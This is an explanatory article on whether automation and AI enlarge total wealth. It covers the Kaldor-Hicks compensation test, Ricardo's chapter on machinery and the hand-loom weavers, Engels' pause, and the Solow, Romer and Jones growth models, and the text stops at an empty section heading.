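# Automation as a positive-sum process, and whether AI can create wealth without limit

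## What it means to say that automation enlarges the total

Automation replaces human labour in particular tasks with machines or software. Economists have argued since David Ricardo, in the early nineteenth century, about whether it makes a society richer as a whole or only moves income from some people to others. Artificial intelligence (AI), software that does work that used to need human thought, has added another argument about whether the gains have any limit.

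AI continues a long history of automation. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2019) lists looms, steam engines, electric power and computers as past automation. For the future it lists driverless cars, then the work of paralegals and pathologists, then "maybe researchers, maybe everyone". *Past Automation and Future AI* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) traces automation on the farm from hoes to horse-drawn ploughs, tractors and satellite guidance, and treats AI that writes software as the latest step in the same sequence. Machines take over tasks, and a task is seldom a whole job. For example, a farmer with a tractor no longer walks behind a plough but still decides what to sow.

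### Output, income and wealth

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the market value of the finished goods and services that a country produces in a year. Real GDP is GDP adjusted for inflation, and the growth rates below are all for real GDP. GDP also measures a country's total income, because someone receives whatever buyers spend on output.

Income is a flow, measured per year, while wealth is a stock, the value of what people own on a given day. A machine that would sell for 1,000 and earns its owner 100 a year counts as 1,000 of wealth and 100 of yearly income. Wealth can change without income, as when a jump in share prices raises measured wealth overnight without any increase in output. The models in this debate are mostly models of output, so "wealth without limit" nearly always means income without limit.

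Productivity is output per unit of input. The most common measure is labour productivity, or output per hour of work, and automation raises it almost by definition. If a workshop makes 1,000 shirts with five people where it used to need ten, output per worker has doubled. But this measure doesn't count the machines the workshop bought. Total factor productivity (TFP) is output per unit of labour and capital combined, and its growth is the part of output growth that growth in inputs does not explain. Economists calculate it by weighting the growth of each input by the share of income that input earns. *Economic growth under transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2020), a survey of growth models, puts capital's historical share at about a third in developed countries. Suppose capital grows by 3 percent in a year, hours of work stay flat and output rises by 2 percent. Capital accounts for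 a third of 3 percent, or one percentage point of the output growth, and TFP accounts for the other point.

The labour share is the part of national income that workers receive as pay. The rest goes to the owners of capital, land and other assets. In the 2023 version of their survey, Trammell and Korinek say that modern growth theory rests on two regularities, a roughly constant labour share and a roughly constant growth rate of output per head. Economists call these the Kaldor facts, after Nicholas Kaldor. If output grows fast enough, workers' pay can rise even while the labour share falls.

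### Gains, losses and the compensation test

Suppose an economy has a yearly income of 1,000, of which workers earn 650 and owners 350. A new machine then raises the owners' income by 100 and lowers the workers' by 60. Total income rises to 1,040, while the labour share falls from 65 to about 57 percent. The change is positive-sum because total gains exceed total losses. If the owners had gained only 60, it would have been a zero-sum transfer.

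"All parties" includes people who neither own the machine nor compete with it. If its fumes did 45 of damage to the neighbours, the sum would be minus 5. Economists call this damage an externality, a cost that falls on others and that the buyer does not count when deciding to buy the machine.

A Pareto improvement is a change that leaves someone better off and no one worse off. The machine is not one, because the workers lose 60. It does pass a weaker standard, the compensation test, because the owners could compensate the workers in full and still gain 40.

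The test came out of an argument over the Corn Laws, the British duties on imported grain that Parliament repealed in 1846. Repeal helped people who bought bread and hurt landlords. According to the encyclopedia article *Welfare Economics*, Roy Harrod argued in 1938 that one could call the community's gain larger than the landlords' loss only by treating everyone as equal in some sense, and Lionel Robbins thought economists had no warrant for doing that. Kaldor replied in 1939 that the comparison was unnecessary, because it was enough to show that the rest of the community would still be better off after compensating every loser in full. He called whether compensation should actually be paid "a political question", as quoted in Feldman's *Kaldor-Hicks compensation* in The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics and the Law.

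Hicks (1939) adopted the same test in *The Foundations of Welfare Economics*, one of its founding texts. He wrote that reformers had usually not compensated the losers, and that economic progress "has accumulated a roll of victims". He did not conclude that they always should. In a footnote he considered the view that people ought to have allowed for such risks, and he thought it probably decisive for ordinary changes that raise productivity, "such as inventions". This leaves open whether a machine able to do most people's work would count as an ordinary change.

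In the example, whether both sides gain depends on the payment. If the owners pay 30, the workers are still 30 worse off. A payment of 60 fully compensates the workers and makes the machine a Pareto improvement. At 80 each side is 20 ahead, and above 100 the owners would rather not have the machine. None of these payments restores the labour share, which counts pay but not transfers. Hicks also warned that compensation can itself reduce production, such as through the taxes that fund it. Suppose the owners lose an extra 0.7 in output for each unit that reaches the workers. Delivering 60 then takes 102 from the owners, more than the 100 they gained. The machine passes the test if these losses are ignored, but no available payment makes everyone better off.

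Total welfare can also fall when total money rises. Suppose ten workers share the 650 and a single owner has the 350. Each worker loses about 9 percent of income and the owner gains about 29 percent. If a given percentage change matters equally to everyone, ten losses of 9 percent outweigh one gain of 29 percent. Kaldor and Hicks built their test to avoid this kind of weighing. Feldman explains that most twentieth-century economists gave up comparing one person's satisfaction with another's because nobody could find an accepted way to measure it, whereas they could measure and compare money.

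The test also has a logical flaw. Tibor Scitovsky showed in 1941 that when a change brings more of one good and less of another, the gainers may be able to compensate the losers, while those who would gain from reversing the change could also compensate everyone else. Both the change and its reversal then pass the test. He proposed accepting a change only if it passes and its reversal fails. The contradiction cannot arise if there is only one good or if relative prices stay the same, which is why a total in plain money seems free of the problem. Automation changes relative prices because it makes some goods much cheaper and others hardly cheaper at all. Paul Samuelson added in 1950 that a rise in real national income does not establish that society as a whole has better possibilities. Applied economists use such totals anyway, and Feldman grants that doing so takes "a leap of faith". GDP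 growth is good evidence of a larger total at market prices, but weaker evidence of anything beyond that.

### Four meanings of "unbounded"

The most modest claim is that automation brings a large level gain, in which output rises to a higher path and growth then returns to its old rate. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) gives electrification and computers as past examples, which made countries permanently richer without permanently raising their growth rates. Elon Musk seemed to be describing a gain of this kind when he told G20 finance ministers in September 2026 that AI would probably enlarge the world economy by 20 to 30 percent, as Bernama's *Musk Forecasts AI To Boost Global Economy By 20-30 Pct* (2026) reported. In an economy that grows at 2 percent a year, a 30 percent lift would be an enormous but bounded gain, equal to about thirteen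 years of growth.

Steady exponential growth has no limit, at least on paper. If output rises by the same percentage every year, it eventually passes any figure. Jones notes in *AI and Our Economic Future* that the United States has grown by roughly 2 percent a year for 150 years. AI might move an economy from one constant growth rate to a higher one. Trammell and Korinek cite the Industrial Revolution as a precedent, because it raised world growth from near zero to over 2 percent.

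Growth can also speed up. If the growth rate keeps doubling every 25 years, from 2 percent now to 4 percent and then 8, it has no upper limit, but output on any given date is still finite. Aghion and colleagues call this a "Type I" growth explosion. They derive it from a model economy in which machines do every task in making goods and technology improves at a steady pace.

Their "Type II" explosion is stranger, because output becomes infinite at a finite date. It can happen when the growth rate rises with the level of technology itself and not merely with the calendar. Write A for the level of technology and let it improve according to

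dA/dt = A^(1+φ)

where φ (phi) measures how strongly existing technology speeds up further progress. Dividing both sides by A gives a growth rate of A^φ. If φ is zero, the rate is constant and growth is ordinary and exponential. If φ is negative, growth slows down as technology advances. If φ is positive, A exceeds every finite value before the date

t* = 1/(φA₀^φ)

where A₀ is the starting level. Put φ at 1 and A₀ at 0.02, so that growth begins at 2 percent a year, and t* is 50 years. Technology takes 25 years to double, then 12.5 years to double again, then 6.25. Infinitely many doublings fit inside the half-century. For the first decade or two this path would be hard to tell from the steady kind.

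Nobody in this literature expects infinite output. Trammell and Korinek write that basic physics makes both infinite output and eternal exponential growth impossible. (At 2 percent a year, an economy would grow about 400-million-fold in a thousand years.) They do take seriously a path that resembles one of these curves for a while, until land, energy or something else runs short. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) also distinguishes a literal singularity, which cannot happen, from a strong acceleration, which could. The disagreement is over how fast output will grow and for how long.

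"Explosive growth" strictly means growth whose rate keeps rising, but many writers use a threshold instead. Davidson, in a 2021 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, set it at more than 30 percent a year for gross world product, the output of all countries together, while *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) uses growth ten times faster than today's. An economy growing at a steady 35 percent a year would pass Davidson's threshold but wouldn't meet the strict definition, because its growth would only be exponential.

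### The arithmetic of growth rates

Growth rates are hard to judge intuitively because small differences compound. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, advise first deciding how much richer people will be in 15 years, then working out the required growth rate. An economy that becomes X times as large in 15 years grows at an annual rate of X^(1/15) − 1. To double in that time, it must grow 4.7 percent a year, more than twice the long-run American average. To grow tenfold, it must grow 16.6 percent a year.

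| Growth per year | Years to double | Size after 15 years | Size after 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 | 1.3 times | 1.8 times |
| 4.7% | 15 | 2 times | 4 times |
| 10% | 7.3 | 4.2 times | 17 times |
| 16.6% | 4.5 | 10 times | 100 times |
| 30% | 2.6 | 51 times | 2,620 times |
| 100% | 1 | 32,768 times | about 1 billion times |

These figures assume that the new growth rate starts at once. Moll and Imas note that it would not, so later growth has to be faster to make up for the slow early years. If growth stays at 2 percent for the first five years, doubling by year 15 requires growth of 6.1 percent a year for the remaining ten, and a tenfold rise requires almost 25 percent a year.

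### Who expects very fast growth

Moll and Imas collect statements from several prominent people in AI whose growth figures fall well down that table. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, says that AI could push growth to something like 10 to 15 percent a year. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in the essay *Situational Awareness* that the decade ahead could bring 30 percent a year "and beyond". Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, advised people in a post to include "economic doublings" in their picture of the 2030s, which Moll and Imas read as growth of 100 percent a year. Musk endorsed the post, which seems at odds with what he told the finance ministers, since an economy that doubles every year grows 30 percent in under five months.

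Moll and Imas accept that standard growth theory permits such rates, but they doubt that the real economy will meet the conditions. They think 4 to 5 percent is a much more reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years, and have bet money that real GDP per head in the United States will grow by less than 15 percent in every year through 2033. They also note that Anthropic's published scenarios reach double digits only in the case labelled "extreme". AI Frontiers found forecasts ranging from 0.1 percent to 30 percent for how much AI will add to annual growth over the coming decade.

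A spread that wide comes from different beliefs about how machines, workers and ideas combine to make output, not from arithmetic. Those beliefs bear on two questions. The first is whether automation makes a society richer as a whole, counting the people it displaces, or mainly moves income from workers to owners. The second is whether the total, if it does grow, has a limit and how far off it is.

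## 1817 to 1850: Ricardo changes his mind about machinery

David Ricardo, a stockbroker turned economist, published *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* in 1817. In the third edition, in 1821, he added chapter 31, "On Machinery", in which he gave up his belief that machines benefit every class of society.

Ricardo divided society into landlords who lived on rent, capitalists who lived on profit and labourers who lived on wages. He had thought that a labour-saving machine helped all three through lower prices. The first capitalist to use it would make extra profits until competition pushed the price down to the new, lower cost. After that, everyone gained as a buyer. Suppose a machine lets the same workers make four times as many stockings, but customers want only twice as many. Half the stocking-makers lose their jobs. Ricardo assumed that the capital that used to pay them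 would still be there, and that its owner would hire them to make something else. He thought there would always be something else to make because, as Adam Smith had observed, the stomach limits the desire for food but nothing limits the desire for clothes, houses and furniture. Money wages would stay the same and buy more.

Ricardo held this view until shortly before he retracted it, writing in a letter of March 1820 that machinery "never diminishes the demand for labour" (quoted in Amendola and Gaffard (2009), *Revisiting the ‘machinery effect’*). Acemoglu and Johnson (2024), in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, think that events changed his mind, since he had rejected the opposite case when the economist John Barton put it to him in 1817. As a member of Parliament, he then sat on a committee on poor relief while hand-loom weavers were protesting about their falling pay. In August 1819,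 in the "Peterloo Massacre", the authorities violently broke up a demonstration in Manchester for political reform, a cause many weavers had backed. A summary from the MIT Stone Center (2026) presents the weavers' collapse as the reason Ricardo changed his mind, but the paper itself calls this only likely. The 1820 letter counts against this explanation, because he wrote it seven months after Peterloo. Samuelson (1994), in *La Falacia Clásica Clásica*, the Spanish translation of an article on the classical economists, repeats an older account that a private remark by John Lewis Mallet may have sent Ricardo back to Barton's argument.

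### The capitalist with £20,000

Ricardo's example is a capitalist who both farms and manufactures necessities. He has £7,000 in buildings and tools and £13,000 in food and other necessities. Over the year he pays £13,000 in wages, and his workers spend it on the necessities. By the end they have produced £15,000 worth of new ones. He consumes £2,000 of that, a 10 percent profit on his capital, and has £13,000 left to start again.

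The next year he has half his workers build a machine. He still pays everyone, so nobody suffers yet. But the other half produce only £7,500 worth of necessities. After he consumes his usual £2,000, he has £5,500 left to pay wages. His capital is still worth £20,000, counting the £7,500 machine, but much less of it is now food and other necessities.

| | Ordinary year | Year of building the machine | Each year after |
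|---|---|---|---|
| Wages paid | £13,000 | £13,000 | £5,500 |
| Necessities produced | £15,000 | £7,500 | £7,500 |
| Machine produced | none | £7,500 | none |
| Profit | £2,000 | £2,000 | £2,000 |
| Left for next year's wages | £13,000 | £5,500 | £5,500 |

Ricardo called the whole year's output the gross produce and the part left for profit and rent the net produce. Gross produce is close to what economists now call national income. In the example, gross produce halves while net produce stays at £2,000. The fund that pays wages falls by 58 percent, and more than half the workers lose their jobs. Ricardo wrote that his mistake had been to suppose that gross income must rise whenever net income rises. The capitalist looks only at net produce, so he has no reason to care if gross produce falls.

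This machine is negative-sum by the accounting in the previous section. Workers lose £7,500 a year and the capitalist's profit stays the same, although it may buy more if goods become cheaper. Freni and Salvadori (2016), in *Ricardo on Machinery*, rebuilt the example in modern production theory and found a reason for the capitalist to build the machine anyway. If it works only on land that is better than the worst land in use, he can expect extra profit at first. Once farmers adopt the machine, landlords raise the rent on that land and take the gain. The general rate of profit stays at 10 percent because it depends on conditions on the worst land, which have not changed.

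Ricardo said the example would work equally well for a cloth manufacturer, and cloth was the industry people were arguing about. Freni and Salvadori found that the example needs a much stronger assumption for cloth. Workers buy cloth, so a cheaper way of making it changes the rate of profit, unless the old and new methods happen to be equally profitable when the machine arrives. Freni and Salvadori don't conclude that harm to workers is rare, because the assumptions serve mainly to isolate the effect.

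Ricardo also gave a simpler case, in which output need not fall. A farmer employs a hundred men and finds that the food that supports fifty of them would yield more if he fed it to horses. If he switches, his profit and the farm's total output may both rise, but some of the men lose their jobs unless output rises enough for him to keep them as well as the horses. The change is positive-sum, though some people lose, and it probably describes most automation better than the £20,000 example does.

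### Why he still opposed discouraging machines

In the chapter, Ricardo wrote that workers' belief that machinery often harmed them was "not founded on prejudice and error". But he gave several reasons why the state should not discourage machines.

Ricardo had assumed a sudden invention to make the principle clear, but real inventions arrive gradually. Capitalists usually buy machines with new savings and leave the existing wage fund alone, so demand for labour keeps growing, though more slowly than capital. Cheaper goods also let capitalists live as well as before on less money and save the difference. Ricardo expected these yearly savings to "soon" create a fund larger than the gross income originally lost. And if a country held back its machines, capital would go abroad and employ nobody at home, where machines would still have needed people to build and run them.

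Ricardo also argued that employment depended on how the rich spent their money, since a landlord who keeps servants employs more people than one who spends the same income on furniture. In a version of Freni and Salvadori's model in which landlords buy handmade luxuries, the landlords' rents would have to rise by £8,250 a year before their spending replaced the £7,500 of lost employment.

Readers have disagreed about which half of the chapter to believe. According to Hollander (2019), in *Retrospectives*, Malthus and McCulloch thought it supported working-class opposition to machinery, while John Stuart Mill and John Hicks found in it the answer to that opposition.

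### Whether the argument is consistent

The Swedish economist Knut Wicksell objected in the 1920s that under free competition a profitable invention could not reduce total output. He argued that displaced workers would accept lower wages, which would make it profitable to employ them again using the old methods. Nicholas Kaldor and George Stigler also thought Ricardo was wrong. Samuelson (1988) proved in *Mathematical Vindication of Ricardo on Machinery* that Ricardo's conclusion does follow if population adjusts until wages just cover subsistence, as Ricardo assumed in much of his work.

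In an invented example, corn is the only good and there are 100 acres. Each acre takes one worker and yields 10 bushels a year. Workers are paid the 6 bushels a year they need to live, so the 100 workers receive 600 bushels and landlords receive 400. Then someone finds a method that needs only half a worker per acre and yields 8 bushels. At the same wage, the new method leaves landlords 5 bushels an acre instead of 4, so they switch and half the workers lose their jobs.

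The unemployed bid wages down. At 4 bushels either method leaves the landlord 6 an acre, so landlords can take everyone back, and output returns to 1,000. Wicksell's argument ends here, with wages lower and output intact. But nobody can live on 4 bushels. The population shrinks until 50 workers farm all 100 acres by the new method, again at a wage of 6. Output is now 800, of which workers receive 300 and landlords 500. Net produce has risen by 100 and gross produce has fallen by 200, without any lasting failure of markets to clear. (Nor does the argument need a shortage of buyers, which was the subject of a separate quarrel over general gluts.)

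The proof depends heavily on the shrinking population. If the population stays at 100, the invention only transfers 200 bushels a year from workers to landlords. Britain's population was growing faster than before, so the proof shows that Ricardo was consistent, but not that he described Britain.

Samuelson defended Ricardo's conclusion but not all of his reasoning. In the 1994 article, he denied that the harm comes from turning wage funds into fixed equipment, arguing that an invention that replaces machines with raw materials can hurt workers just as much. He also thought Ricardo's reassurances were wishful. Amendola and Gaffard reply that Samuelson misunderstood what the classical economists meant by the wage fund. On their reading, Ricardo's example describes the period after a society has put resources into a machine but before it has the extra output. The unemployment is then temporary,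 and how long it lasts depends on how well the economy coordinates the change. *Professor Samuelson on Sraffa and the classical economists* (2007) also calls Samuelson's interpretation highly questionable, because of how it treats the unemployment that Smith and Ricardo allowed for in normal times.

Ricardo's text better supports the reading that the loss is temporary, since he expected new savings to make up for it. He did not estimate how long that would take, but British wage records allow an estimate.

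### The hand-loom weavers

Making cotton cloth involves spinning raw cotton into yarn and then weaving it. Spinning 100 pounds of cotton took more than 50,000 hours of work in the early 1700s. By about 1795 machines had cut that to 300 hours, according to Acemoglu and Johnson. Spinners rioted in 1779 but then stopped resisting, because cheap yarn created a boom in weaving, which people still did by hand at home. In their best years, from about 1780 to 1800, weavers reputedly earned 40 shillings for a four-day week. Anyone who formed a view of machinery in those years had good reason to be optimistic.

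Hand-loom weavers' weekly pay fell from 240 old pence (20 shillings) in 1806 to 99 pence in 1820 and 75 pence in 1830. In 1835 a parliamentary committee calculated that a weaver's weekly income bought 281 pounds of food around 1800 and 103 pounds around 1820, averaging over flour, oatmeal, potatoes and meat. Cotton factory workers earned about 120 pence a week throughout, but prices rose, so their pay bought slightly less. Acemoglu and Johnson calculate that average real pay across the cotton industry, the most innovative in Britain, fell by about half between 1806 and 1820.

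In the 1810s, textile workers known as Luddites broke machines. The economist Maneschi writes that such attacks were frequent, as were riots by workers who had lost their jobs to machines.

The power loom probably gets too much of the blame for the early fall in pay. Britain had only 2,400 power looms in 1813 and 14,150 in 1820. In the first decade of the century they were hardly faster than a hand loom. In 1820 weaving factories employed about 11,000 people, while there were 240,000 hand-loom weavers, 56,000 more than in 1806. The trade was easy to learn and cheap to enter, so crowding must explain part of the fall. Freni and Salvadori mention another likely cause, the shrinking of the army and navy after 1815. The machines' effect is much clearer after 1820. There were at least 100,000 power looms by 1833, and by the mid-1820s one could do the work of seven hand looms.

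Most weavers stayed in the trade anyway. Lancashire had few other jobs for them until factories expanded in the 1820s, and the factories preferred women and children, who were cheaper and easier to control. Some weavers also refused factory discipline. Acemoglu and Johnson draw on the historian E. P. Thompson, who described weaving families that worked together at home and chose their own hours. Wage figures don't measure the loss of that way of working.

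### Engels' pause

Friedrich Engels wrote in 1845 that British industrialists were growing rich on the misery of wage earners. Allen (2009) named the period for him in *Engels' pause*. By Allen's figures, output per worker rose by 46 percent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12 percent. Between 1840 and 1900, output per worker rose by 90 percent and real wages by 123 percent. The wage figures come from the economic historian Charles Feinstein, who divided manual workers' average earnings by the cost of living. Allen found that the profit rate rose from about 10 percent to over 20 percent during the pause.

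Allen explains both periods with one growth model. The key assumption is that capital and labour cannot easily replace each other, with an elasticity of substitution of only about 0.2. Each new industrial job needed equipment, a house and a share of a town's streets, and more workers could not make up for a lack of these. When technology improved after 1800, capital became scarce relative to what the new methods required, so its owners collected most of the gain. But capitalists saved about a fifth of their profits, while workers on average saved nothing, so higher profits led to more investment. By the middle of the century there was enough capital to match the technology, and wages began to rise with productivity.

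This is Ricardo's argument about saving, applied to a specific period. At Allen's saving rate, the capitalist in Ricardo's example would add about 2 percent a year to his capital. He would need about 16 years to replace the missing £7,500 of wages, even if he spent all the new capital on wages. A growing workforce makes the wait longer, and when Allen ran the model without population growth, the pause disappeared.

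Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, disputes much of this. He recalculated the 46 percent by Allen's method and got 39, and noted that using Allen's preferred cost-of-living index raises wage growth from 12 percent to 18. Over the same sixty years, wages rise by 35 percent in Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf's series and by 46.5 percent in Gregory Clark's. On Clark's figures, workers did better than the economy as a whole. Allen and Crafts both reject Clark's series, so the dispute between them is narrower. The table gives Crafts's estimates, with Allen's labour share alongside.

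| Year | Output per worker (1770 = 100) | Real wages (1770 = 100) | Labour share, Crafts | Labour share, Allen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1770 | 100 | 100 | 61% | 57% |
| 1800 | 114 | 109 | 56% | 56% |
| 1820 | 116 | 112 | 59% | 48% |
| 1840 | 144 | 127 | 59% | 49% |
| 1850 | 154 | 149 | 65% | 47% |
| 1860 | 164 | 155 | 60% | 44% |

Wages still lag behind output in Crafts's columns, mostly between 1820 and 1850, yet the labour share does not fall. This is possible because workers and employers faced different prices. Cloth was getting cheaper much faster than bread, so an employer had to sell more and more cloth to pay a weekly wage that bought the same amount of bread. To find labour's share of output, one has to divide wages by the price of what the country produced. Allen divided by the price of what workers bought because good figures for output prices did not yet exist. Now that they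 do, I see no reason to prefer his method.

Allen checked his result against older estimates in current prices, which show the labour share falling less, from 50 percent in 1801 to 45 percent in 1841.

In Crafts's figures, the profit share still rose from 17 percent of income in 1770 to 31 percent in 1860, but at the expense of landlords, whose share fell from 22 percent to under 9. The price of Britain's exports relative to its imports fell by 44 percent between 1801 and 1840, so overseas buyers of cheap cotton also received part of the benefit of British machines.

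Crafts also stresses that there were few productivity gains to share. TFP grew by less than 0.4 percent a year between 1800 and 1830, and steam power added almost nothing to productivity before 1830. Meanwhile the population was growing three times as fast as it had before 1770. He estimates that under the conditions of earlier centuries, such population growth would have cut real wages by about a quarter by 1820. Instead they rose by 12 percent. He concludes that this period is not a precedent for rapid labour-saving technology that slashes labour's share.

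### What ended the pause

Allen credits capital accumulation and treats cheap American grain and emigration as minor factors. If Crafts is right about prices, food deserves more weight, because the gap between wages and output largely reflected the difference between food prices and the prices of manufactures. Real wages rose by 17 percent in the 1840s, when Parliament repealed the Corn Laws.

Acemoglu and Johnson emphasise the new kinds of work that railways and heavy industry created in design, repair, maintenance and clerical jobs that had barely existed before. The modern task model makes this idea precise. They also argue that workers needed power to claim a share of the gains, and that they eventually got it through votes and trade unions. The timing fits the explanation based on new work better than the political one. Railways spread from the 1830s, when wages began to recover, but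 most urban working men could not vote until after 1867. Railways don't settle the dispute between Allen and his critics, since they were both a huge investment of capital and a source of new jobs. Acemoglu and Johnson expect AI to affect workers as the power loom did if firms use it mainly to replace and monitor people, and to be better for workers if it creates new tasks.

Crafts's figures show the average British worker's wages falling clearly behind output after 1820 and nearly catching up by 1850. Allen's figures show wages lagging for about six decades before they began to keep pace, and labour's share not returning to its late eighteenth-century level until around 1900. Wages were slow to catch up because savings had to pay for equipment for a fast-growing workforce, food stayed expensive and new work was slow to appear. The gains mostly came too late for the hand-loom weavers. Only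 43,000 of them were left in 1850, and someone who had taken up the trade at 20 in 1806 was by then 64. The weavers had repeatedly petitioned Parliament for help, and Parliament had responded mainly with inquiries.

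## From 1956: growth from machines and growth from ideas

In Allen's account, British wages recovered once savings had paid for enough equipment. But in 1956 the American economist Robert Solow showed that a country cannot keep getting richer just by building more machines, as long as the machines need workers. Economists spent the next four decades working out what else keeps growth going, and most settled on ideas.

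### Why saving is not enough

Solow (1956), in *A Contribution to the Theory of Economic Growth*, started from a production function, a formula for how much an economy produces with given inputs. The most common form is the Cobb-Douglas function:

Y = K^α × (A × L)^(1−α)

Y is output, K is capital, L is the number of workers and A is the level of technology. The exponent α (alpha) equals capital's share of income, so a third is a reasonable value. If K and L both double, output doubles. If only K doubles, output rises by 26 percent, because 2^(1/3) is 1.26. Doubling output with the same workforce takes eight times as much capital. Economists call this diminishing returns to capital. A second tractor helps a farmer less than the first did, and a tenth would be idle most of the time.

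Wear and tear doesn't diminish in the same way. Eight times as many machines need eight times as many replacements, with only twice the output to pay for them. Suppose the workforce and technology stay fixed, with A at 1, and write k and y for capital and output per worker. If people save a fraction s of output and 5 percent of capital wears out each year, capital stops growing when

s × k^(1/3) = 0.05 × k

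Solving this gives y = √(s/0.05). At a saving rate of 20 percent, capital settles at 8 and output at 2, with 0.4 of new investment each year replacing the 0.4 that wears out. If people double their saving rate, output per worker eventually rises by only 41 percent, a factor of √2, because s is inside a square root.

| Years after saving doubles | Output per worker | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
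| 0 | 2.00 | 1.7% |
| 21 | 2.45 | 0.6% |
| 50 | 2.69 | 0.2% |
| Long run | 2.83 | 0% |

The extra growth lasts for decades and then stops, leaving income higher but growing no faster than before. People's consumption rises by only 6 percent, because they now spend 60 percent of the larger income instead of 80 percent of the smaller one. To raise income by another 41 percent, they would have to save 80 percent of it.

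If A grows by 2 percent a year, output per worker eventually grows by 2 percent a year too, whatever the saving rate. In Solow's model, all long-run growth in living standards therefore comes from technology, but the model does not explain where technology comes from.

A year later Solow measured how much that omission mattered. In *Technical Change and the Aggregate Production Function* (1957), he studied the United States from 1909 to 1949, when output per hour of work doubled. Extra capital per hour accounted for only about an eighth of the increase. He attributed the rest to "technical change", which economists now call TFP growth.

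A residual of this kind also picks up better-educated workers, and mistakes in the data. Moses Abramovitz, who had found a similarly large one in 1956, called it a "measure of our ignorance". Later economists reassigned part of it to schooling and to better machines. But what remained was still large, and none of this work rescued the idea that piling up more of the same machines could sustain growth. (The result would change if machines could replace workers altogether, since capital would then have nothing fixed to run up against.)

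### What is different about ideas

In *Endogenous Technological Change*, Paul Romer (1990) treated technology as something people produce on purpose and for profit. His argument starts from the premise that ideas, unlike everything else in the production function, are non-rival. Any number of farmers can use the same method of rotating crops, but only one at a time can drive a tractor.

A country could double its output by building a second copy of every farm and factory and doubling its workforce. The new farms and factories could use existing inventions, such as the tractor, so doubling capital and labour is enough to double output. Doubling the stock of ideas as well must more than double it. In the formula above, doubling K, L and A together multiplies output by 3.2.

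This creates a problem of who pays for ideas. If competing firms pay for every worker and machine according to what each adds to output, those payments use up all the output and leave nothing for the inventor. Someone therefore has to be able to charge more than the cost of production, usually by holding a patent or keeping the idea secret. For example, a pill might cost 100 million to develop and 1 to make. At a price of 1, the inventor never recovers the 100 million. At a price of 5, the inventor recovers it after 25 million sales, but a patient who would pay only 3 goes without, even though the pill costs 1 to make. The pill still adds to total wealth, but by less than it could.

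Non-rivalry supports an optimistic answer to Ricardo's question. One person's use of an idea doesn't limit anyone else's, so the potential gains from an invention grow with the number of people who can use it. However, the invention's owner may still collect a large part of those gains, and the owners of whatever it makes obsolete lose out.

Romer assumed that each researcher adds to the stock of ideas in proportion to its size. With S for the number of researchers and c for a constant, this means

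dA/dt = c × S × A

so technology grows at the rate c × S. A constant number of researchers is enough for exponential growth that never ends. If a million researchers produce growth of 2 percent a year, two million produce 4 percent, and they do so permanently.

### Whether ideas run out

Romer's assumption needs some reason to expect a steady supply of new ideas. Martin Weitzman (1998) gave a reason in *Recombinant Growth*, which is that new ideas are combinations of old ones. Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci (2026) retell his main example in *Bridging Distant Ideas*. Thomas Edison said he arrived at electric lighting for homes by combining his light bulb, which he called an electric candle, with the existing system for piping gas into houses.

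The number of possible pairs grows much faster than the number of ideas. A hundred ideas form 4,950 pairs, and a thousand form 499,500. Suppose one pair in a hundred is useful, and people try every new pair in each round. Starting from 100 ideas, the stock grows to about 150, then 212, 324, 624 and more than 2,000. But the last of these rounds requires testing 142,000 pairs. If the available researchers can test only 10,000 a round, they add 100 useful ideas each time, which is a shrinking percentage of the growing stock. Weitzman concluded that growth may eventually be limited by people's capacity to turn possible ideas into usable ones, since there will be no shortage of possible ideas.

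AI could raise that capacity, but Bazzichi and colleagues found that competition complicates the effect. In their model, firms choose how distant the ideas they combine should be. Distant combinations fail more often but earn more when they succeed. AI makes them easier, so firms may at first try more distant combinations as machines take over research tasks. But AI also helps rivals, so a successful inventor has less time to profit before a rival's invention takes over the market. This makes risky projects less attractive, and past some level of automation, firms in the model can return to small improvements. Knowledge may still grow faster because the improvements come more often, or it may grow more slowly if firms become cautious enough.

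They also cite evidence in both directions. Hao and colleagues (2026) found that natural scientists who use AI publish about three times as many papers as those who don't, while the range of topics has narrowed by almost 5 percent. Prolific scientists may also be quicker to take up AI, so the tools may not explain the whole difference. But Hill and Stein (2026) found that basic research on proteins with previously unknown structures increased after the release of AlphaFold2, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins.

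### Jones and the number of researchers

Charles Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, compared Romer's equation with US data. The number of scientists and engineers in research and development rose from fewer than 200,000 in 1950 to nearly a million by the late 1980s. If growth were proportional to the number of researchers, the growth rate should have risen about fivefold, but it hadn't risen at all.

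Jones kept the non-rival ideas and changed the equation. In the notation that many later papers use, it is

dA/dt = c × R^λ × A^(1−β)

where R is research effort. The exponent λ (lambda) is at most 1 and allows for duplication, as when two teams chase the same discovery. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Romer's version is the special case in which λ is 1 and β is 0. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of technology:

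g = c × R^λ / A^β

For g to stay constant, the top of this fraction must grow as fast as the bottom. If research effort grows at the rate n, the top grows at λ × n and the bottom at β × g. Setting them equal gives

g = λ × n / β

The number of researchers no longer appears, only its growth rate. For example, if λ is 1, β is 3 and research effort grows by 4.5 percent a year, technology grows by 1.5 percent a year. If the number of researchers then stops growing, technology keeps improving, but its growth keeps slowing, to about 0.5 percent a year after fifty years and 0.3 percent after a hundred. Permanently doubling the number of researchers raises the level of technology by 26 percent in the long run but does not change its eventual growth rate. Extra research therefore has the same kind of effect in Jones's model as extra saving has in Solow's.

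Economists call this semi-endogenous growth. People's decisions produce the technology, but the long-run growth rate depends on population growth, which research policy hardly affects. Ideas come from researchers, whose number can grow faster than the population only while a rising share of people go into research, and that share cannot exceed 100 percent. Many countries now have falling birth rates, so under this theory their growth should slow unless something other than people can do research.

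### The cost of Moore's law

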